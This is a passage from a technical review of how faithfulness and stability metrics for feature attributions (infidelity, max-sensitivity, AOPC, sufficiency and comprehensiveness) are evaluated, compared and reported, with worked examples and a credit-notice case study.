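*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) evaluates metrics without needing a correct attribution. Its library, MetaQuantus, changes either the input images or the model's weights and checks how the metric responds. After a minor change, which leaves the predicted class the same, the metric should give similar scores and rank the attribution methods in the same order. After a disruptive change, which alters the predicted class, the scores should be worse. To change the weights, for example, MetaQuantus multiplies each one by a random number with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 for a minor change or 2 for a disruptive one.

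They applied this to ten metrics, including max-sensitivity but not infidelity. Of the ten, faithfulness correlation is the most closely related to infidelity. The next table gives the results on ImageNet. Most cells have two numbers because one test changes the images and another changes the weights. We calculated the last column, which shows what a metric would get if it returned random numbers.

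| Criterion | Max-sensitivity | Faithfulness correlation | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores after a minor change | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Different scores after a disruptive change | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.55, 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Same ranking after a minor change | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Worse scores after a disruptive change | 0.45, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Overall average | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

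A perfect result on every criterion is 1, and Hedström and colleagues point out that no metric achieves it overall. The first criterion makes this almost impossible because it is the average p-value from a statistical test of whether the scores have shifted. If a minor change has no systematic effect, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Max-sensitivity's 0.51 and 0.45 are therefore about what we would expect from a metric that is not systematically affected by minor changes.

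Max-sensitivity's best results are for ranking. After a minor change, it put more than 90% of the attribution methods in the same position as before. Hedström and colleagues suggest that stability metrics do well because they already combine results from many random neighbours. The Lipschitz ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had an overall average of 0.615, almost the same as max-sensitivity's 0.610.

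The 0.02 in the fourth row is more surprising. In one of the two tests, disruptive changes nearly always lowered max-sensitivity, so the attributions appeared more stable after the disruption. If that test changed the images, the formula may be the cause, because Hedström and colleagues divide by the length of the input and strong noise can make an image's vector longer. If it changed the weights, the scrambled network may have had more stable attributions. Max-sensitivity does not measure whether the model works, so that would not be an error.

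Faithfulness correlation did barely better than random numbers. The test ranked three attribution methods, so each would keep its position a third of the time by chance, and the observed shares were 34% and 33%. Pixel-flipping, a faithfulness metric that removes pixels in order of importance like the deletion metric, did better, with about 71% of positions kept.

Infidelity might share the weakness of faithfulness correlation, because both compare predicted and actual output changes over a random sample of perturbations. Captum and Quantus draw only ten perturbations by default, so sampling error alone could change the ranking. Running the MetaQuantus tests on infidelity with different numbers of perturbations would show whether drawing more solves the problem.

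Hedström and colleagues caution that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. A metric that always gave the brightest map the best score could rank maps very consistently without measuring anything about the model.

### Benchmarks with known attributions

Synthetic data can provide correct explanations for a direct test. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023), which introduced the textured images used with the decision trees, describes an early example by Cortez and Embrechts. They created 1,000 samples with four features each and calculated the labels from a weighted sum of the features. They trained a model to predict the labels and used the weights from the sum as the correct explanation.

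Hedström and colleagues raise the usual objection to planted answers, that the trained model may work differently from the labelling formula. We can avoid this by using the formula itself as the model. In the formula for the shapes, we treat each kind of shape as one feature. For a picture with one circle, one square and one cross, the output is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 11/12$. Removing any combination of the shapes lowers the output by the sum of the removed terms, so the scores $(1/2, 1/4, 1/6)$ have zero infidelity. If we remove one randomly chosen kind at a time, three equal scores of 11/36 have an infidelity of 0.020, and an all-zero attribution has an infidelity of 0.113.

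This works because each kind of shape contributes separately. If we treat individual shapes as features, it can fail even with this simple formula. Two circles together contribute $\frac{1}{2}\sin(\pi) = 0$. Removing one raises the output by 1/2, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so no pair of scores for the two circles predicts all of these changes.

Infidelity should not only give the correct attribution a perfect score but also rank incorrect ones by how wrong they are, because in practice we usually compare attributions that are all somewhat wrong. Its ranking depends on how often the perturbations change each feature. Suppose one attribution is wrong by 0.1 about circles, another is wrong by 0.2 about crosses, and both are otherwise correct. If we remove the circle in 90% of the draws, the cross in 5% and the square in the rest, their infidelities are 0.009 and 0.002. The second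 attribution gets the better score, although its squared distance from the correct answer is four times as large (0.04 compared with 0.01).

Evaluators can study this on a larger scale with XAI-Units, a library for testing attribution methods. It runs Captum's infidelity and sensitivity functions, and it can also take a correct attribution as input and measure the mean squared error against it. An evaluator can then check whether the two ways of scoring rank the attributions in the same order.

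The perturbations still have to match the kind of attribution the evaluator treats as correct. One of the library's perturbation functions adds Gaussian noise to the input with a default standard deviation of 0.1. In the product example, this noise gives the gradient a better infidelity score than the Shapley values, even if the evaluator has supplied the Shapley values as the correct attribution.

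## Whether the metrics agree with one another and how to choose

Researchers who compare faithfulness metrics usually find that they agree only weakly. If the metrics all measured faithfulness well, we would expect them to give the same attributions the best scores. How an evaluator should respond to the disagreement depends on whether the metrics are noisy, measure different things, or are suited to different questions about the same attribution.

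### Reliability tests from psychometrics

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) borrows three reliability tests from psychology, where researchers also have to judge measures without knowing the correct answers. It treats each image as a rater that scores several attribution methods. It applies the tests to AOPC, removing either the most or the least important pixels first, and to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's faithfulness measure, which changes one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' scores with the changes in output. It does not test infidelity or max-sensitivity.

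They used one network, with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, and all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, and filled removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

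where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Suppose there are only two methods and many images, and one method wins on a share $p$ of them. Two randomly chosen images then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, compared with 1/2 by chance, so $\alpha = (2p-1)^2$. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. To reach 0.65 in this case, one method must win on about 90% of the images.

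The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC with the 100 most important pixels replaced by the average colour and the edge detector included among the methods. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, and to 0.13 when random colours also replaced the average colour. For the faithfulness measure, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

Inter-method reliability is high if different methods score well on the same images. Without the edge detector, the average rank correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for AOPC with the most important pixels first, but only 0.13 to 0.18 for the faithfulness measure.

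For internal consistency, Tomsett and colleagues took one attribution method at a time and correlated two metrics' scores across the images.

| Pair of metrics | Gradient magnitude | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and AOPC, most important first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness and AOPC, least important first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
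| AOPC, most and least important first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| AOPC, most important first, with the two fills | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

(Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance backwards through the network.) Positive values in the third row mean that the two tests disagree, because a high AOPC is good when we remove the most important pixels first and bad when we remove the least important first. With a value of 0.77, the images on which SHAP looks best in one test tend to be those on which it looks worst in the other. This may be because the output falls easily on some images, whichever pixels we remove.

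The average rankings also reversed. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most important pixels were painted over first, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least important ones were. The edge detector does not depend on the network at all, but it got one of the best scores because it rates large areas of flat colour as unimportant, and painting over these removes little information.

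But a low alpha does not prove that a metric is wrong, because the better attribution may really differ between inputs. The levelled-off network from the first section gives an example, with a baseline of 0 and a single perturbation that lowers $x$ by 0.5. At $x = 1.25$ the output falls by 0.25. The gradient predicts no fall and integrated gradients predicts 0.4, so their infidelities are 0.0625 and 0.0225. At $x = 2$ the output does not fall, and the infidelity is 0 for the gradient and 0.0625 for integrated gradients. The ranking reverses even though all four infidelities are exact.

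Average scores can be reliable even when alpha is low. In this experiment, the averages were very precise because they covered 10,000 images. But the method with the best average may not be the best for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues caution that their results come from one model and show only that such metrics can be unreliable.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got better results with metrics based on mosaics. Each mosaic contains four photographs, two of which belong to the class being explained, and a good attribution should put its positive scores on those two. Alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 on ImageNet and reached 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars, which are easy to tell apart. The mosaic metrics still usually ranked the methods differently from one another. Fresz and colleagues also point out that an attribution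 which highlights a single pixel can get a perfect score, so a highly reliable metric of this kind could still give a useless map a high score.

### Larger comparisons

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on 8 image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Their metrics included max-sensitivity and two versions of infidelity, with the noisy baseline and with square patches. They report relatively low correlations between most metrics and conclude that metrics such as infidelity, sensitivity-n and impact coverage need not measure the same property. Low correlations are unsurprising for max-sensitivity, the only one of their metrics designed to measure stability rather than correctness.

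Like Tomsett and colleagues, they correlated scores across images for each method, then averaged over the methods. These correlations do not show whether two metrics would rank the same method best. Two metrics could give their worst scores to different images and still both rank integrated gradients best on average. Conversely, infidelity tends to be high on images to which the model responds strongly, so its two versions could be correlated across images even if they ranked different methods best.

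On ImageNet, the deletion metric's scores with three different fills (the average colour, a blur and random values) correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.87. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different versions of one metric are largely redundant. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), however, argues that the ranking of methods by insertion and deletion is highly sensitive to the fill. Both can be true, because changing the fill can leave the order of the images nearly the same but change which method comes first.

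Gevaert and colleagues also found low values of alpha for most metrics. Rankings were usually most consistent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but no group of metrics was the most consistent on every dataset.

Results did not carry over well between datasets either. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several baselines, which takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images according to most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images according to almost every metric. A developer who chose DeepSHAP for a digit classifier because of its ImageNet results would have used more computation and got worse scores on most images.

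Sometimes different groups of methods do well on different metrics. On the larger images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some metrics, and DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and a version of integrated gradients did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest this is because the first two produce coarse maps and the others fine-grained ones. Which group scores well may then depend on whether the metric removes single pixels or whole segments.

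*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* applied LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (occluding one feature at a time) to three kinds of model on 32 tabular datasets. The table shows average results for models with an F1-score, a measure of accuracy, between 70% and 75%, on examples that all three models classified correctly.

| Metric | Better | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
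|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | High | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity | Low | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
| Max-sensitivity | Low | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's faithfulness estimate separates the methods widely, while selectivity, which removes features in order of importance, hardly separates them. The study attributes ablation's high faithfulness to the method and the metric removing features in similar ways, an example of the circularity discussed earlier. LIME had the lowest faithfulness estimate but the best max-sensitivity, so its ranking depends on which of the two is reported.

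Some of the sensitivity results also suggest that the settings differed between the two metrics. For models with an F1-score between 90% and 95%, LIME's max-sensitivity (0.172) was lower than its average sensitivity (0.181). The largest of a set of distances can't be smaller than their average, so the study must have used different perturbed inputs or different divisors for the two metrics. It used Quantus, whose default noise differs between them.

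### A proof that rankings can reverse

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which of two attributions is better, even when there is no sampling error. Their model has four features, each either 1 or 0. The input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros. These are the outputs that the proof needs:

| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
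| All | 20 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Removing a feature never raises the output, so the result does not depend on a model that behaves strangely in that respect.

To measure infidelity, one of the four features is removed at random, each with equal probability. Removing them lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively, so the attribution $A = (12, 3, 2, 1)$ has zero infidelity. For $B = (2, 4, 3, 1)$, the errors are 10, 1, 1 and 0, and the mean of their squares gives an infidelity of $102/4 = 25.5$. For $C = (2, 1, 4, 3)$, the errors are 10, 2, 2 and 2, which gives $112/4 = 28$.

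Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two highest-scoring features. For $A$, these are the first and second. Keeping only these reduces the output from 20 to 1, so the sufficiency is 19. Removing them reduces it to 6, so the comprehensiveness is 14. The top features are the second and third for $B$, and the third and fourth for $C$. The same calculation for $B$ and $C$ gives the next three columns. We added the last column.

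| Attribution | Infidelity, one feature removed (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Infidelity, pairs removed, optimal scaling (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0** | 19 | 14 | 85.2 |
| B | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 27.7 |
| C | 28 | 14 | **19** | **8.1** |

A different attribution scores best on each of the three original metrics, so any two of these metrics rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. For example, $A$ scores better than $B$ on infidelity but worse on sufficiency.

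Infidelity removes single features here, while the other two metrics remove pairs, and this difference alone might explain the disagreement. To check, the last column gives infidelity computed from the four pairs that the other two metrics remove, with equal probability. After optimal scaling, the order is $C$, $B$, $A$, whereas with single removals it is $A$, $B$, $C$, with or without scaling. Changing the perturbations can therefore reverse infidelity's ranking of these attributions and make it agree with comprehensiveness, though it still disagrees with sufficiency, which ranks $B$ above $C$.

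The proof shows only that reversals are possible. Experiments such as those of Tomsett and Gevaert are needed to measure how often they happen on real models.

### Three explanations of the disagreement

Some disagreement comes from bad measurement. Ten draws may be too few to estimate infidelity, and two libraries may divide max-sensitivity by different quantities. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, finds that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank methods differently, and attributes this partly to the metrics. Its main evidence is that Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect attribution by Poppi and colleagues, outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. More samples can fix disagreement caused by noise, and a better metric can fix disagreement caused by a flaw that lets bad attributions score well. But the proof above involves no noise, so better measurement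 can't remove all disagreement.

The metrics may also disagree because they measure different properties. Infidelity and max-sensitivity clearly do, since an attribution can be stable but wrong, so a low correlation between them is no reason to distrust either. This explanation is less satisfying for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are all meant to measure faithfulness.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness itself leaves choices open, because an explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a list of scores does not specify one. In the proof, $A$ correctly predicts what happens when we remove one feature, while $C$ correctly identifies which of the three available pairs lowers the output most when removed. Someone has to decide which of these the explanation should do. On this view, the evaluator should ask which metric fits the explanation's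 use instead of looking for the one correct metric.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish this from a deeper dispute about what faithfulness means, such as whether an explanation must match the network's internal computation or only its outputs. They conclude only that the metrics within their framework share one standard, accuracy about the model's outputs. But the framework admits only metrics that use the model through its outputs, so that agreement partly results from how they selected the metrics. Zhang and McMillan's experiment, in which optimised maps kept high insertion scores after the network's original channels had been switched off, suggests that the deeper dispute remains open.

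### What the law on loan rejections settles

Shanklin and colleagues test whether the use determines the metric, as it is supposed to, for the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. They follow the Wells Fargo researchers' procedure from the first section.

The rules require the notice to describe the lender's model, which seems to rule out observational Shapley values if they give credit to a feature the model ignores. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the law and the official interpretation of the rules remain in force.

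The setting also favours some baselines over others. The notice explains why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving them, so the baseline should be an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one near the borderline, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and an outstanding applicant sets a much higher standard. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

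Infidelity tests the size of the scores, but the notice doesn't have to include how much each factor contributed. A metric that tests the selection of factors would therefore suit the notice's purpose better.

How to treat interactions remains open. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting just one of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

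Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not clearly better. It picks out the two interacting factors, but correcting the second adds nothing once the applicant has corrected the first.

| Factors named | Largest drop from correcting one | Drop from correcting both |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries (Shapley values) | 3 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and credit use (single corrections) | 4 | 4 |
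| Late payments and credit use | 4 | 7 |

The last notice does at least as well as the others in both columns, but neither ranking produces it. Credit history and credit use have equal scores in both rankings, so each ranking puts them side by side. Correcting one factor at a time can also miss a factor. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero.

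Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley values must explain why the share of responsibility should decide which reasons appear. They don't propose an alternative rule and leave the choice of assessment and aggregation for future work. Knowing what an explanation is for therefore narrows the choice of metric but doesn't determine it, even in lending, where the law states the purpose unusually clearly.

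### Choosing metrics in practice

Most developers have no regulation to guide their choice of metrics. Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study on the developer's own data, and demonstrate it with 64 ImageNet images. They computed every metric, discarded those with an alpha below 0.3, and kept only one metric from each strongly correlated group. They then used a statistical test to compare each attribution method with random scores, and compared the best methods by the share of images on which each scored better.

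This saves computation, but selecting by alpha favors metrics that are consistent, whether or not they are accurate. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, including the edge detector raised alpha in most cases because it was easy to rank. The evaluator should therefore decide what the attribution is for before running a pilot study. If users will read the scores as amounts, infidelity is a natural choice, with perturbations that resemble the changes they care about. If they will look only at the top few features, comprehensiveness or sufficiency suits that use better. Max-sensitivity can be added in either case.

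Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics instead of one. Averaging the metrics' ranks into a single score would hide their disagreements, so reporting each one separately is better.

### What to report alongside a score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training and the output explained |
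| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display |
| 3 | The baseline or the distribution of baselines |
| 4 | How the method removes or perturbs features |
| 5 | The path or the sampling design |
| 6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not |
| 7 | The number of samples or steps, random seeds and uncertainty |
| 8 | The result of a randomisation test |
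| 9 | At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric |
| 10 | Known failures that may apply |

Most of these items describe the attribution method, but the metrics also have settings that need reporting. For infidelity, a report should give the perturbation distribution, the fill, the output function, the form of the scores, the number of draws, and the infidelity of an all-zero attribution. It should also state whether the evaluator applied optimal scaling and whether any scaling factors were negative. For max-sensitivity, it should give the radius, the range of the input values, the distance measure, the divisor, and the number of draws or the search method.

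These details matter in one of Sarpong and Commey's own illustrations, a short report on Shapley values for a model that predicts the probability of default. The report gives an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the output is a probability, even this small number corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Without the score of an all-zero attribution, we can't tell whether the attribution predicts any of the model's response. The test also adds small amounts of noise, whereas these Shapley values describe what happens when whole features are replaced with other applicants' values.

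The second illustration, for integrated gradients on photographs, reports a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02. It omits the number of draws and the divisor, either of which could change that value substantially.

Sarpong and Commey also suggest a procedure for when two attribution methods disagree. The evaluator first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and their ways of removing features, and then reruns each with more samples to see how much of the difference is approximation error. The evaluator should report that the methods disagree only if a difference remains. The same procedure works for two metrics, with the perturbations and the fill in place of the baselines. In the four-feature example, it would have shown that infidelity and comprehensiveness were computed by removing different numbers of features.
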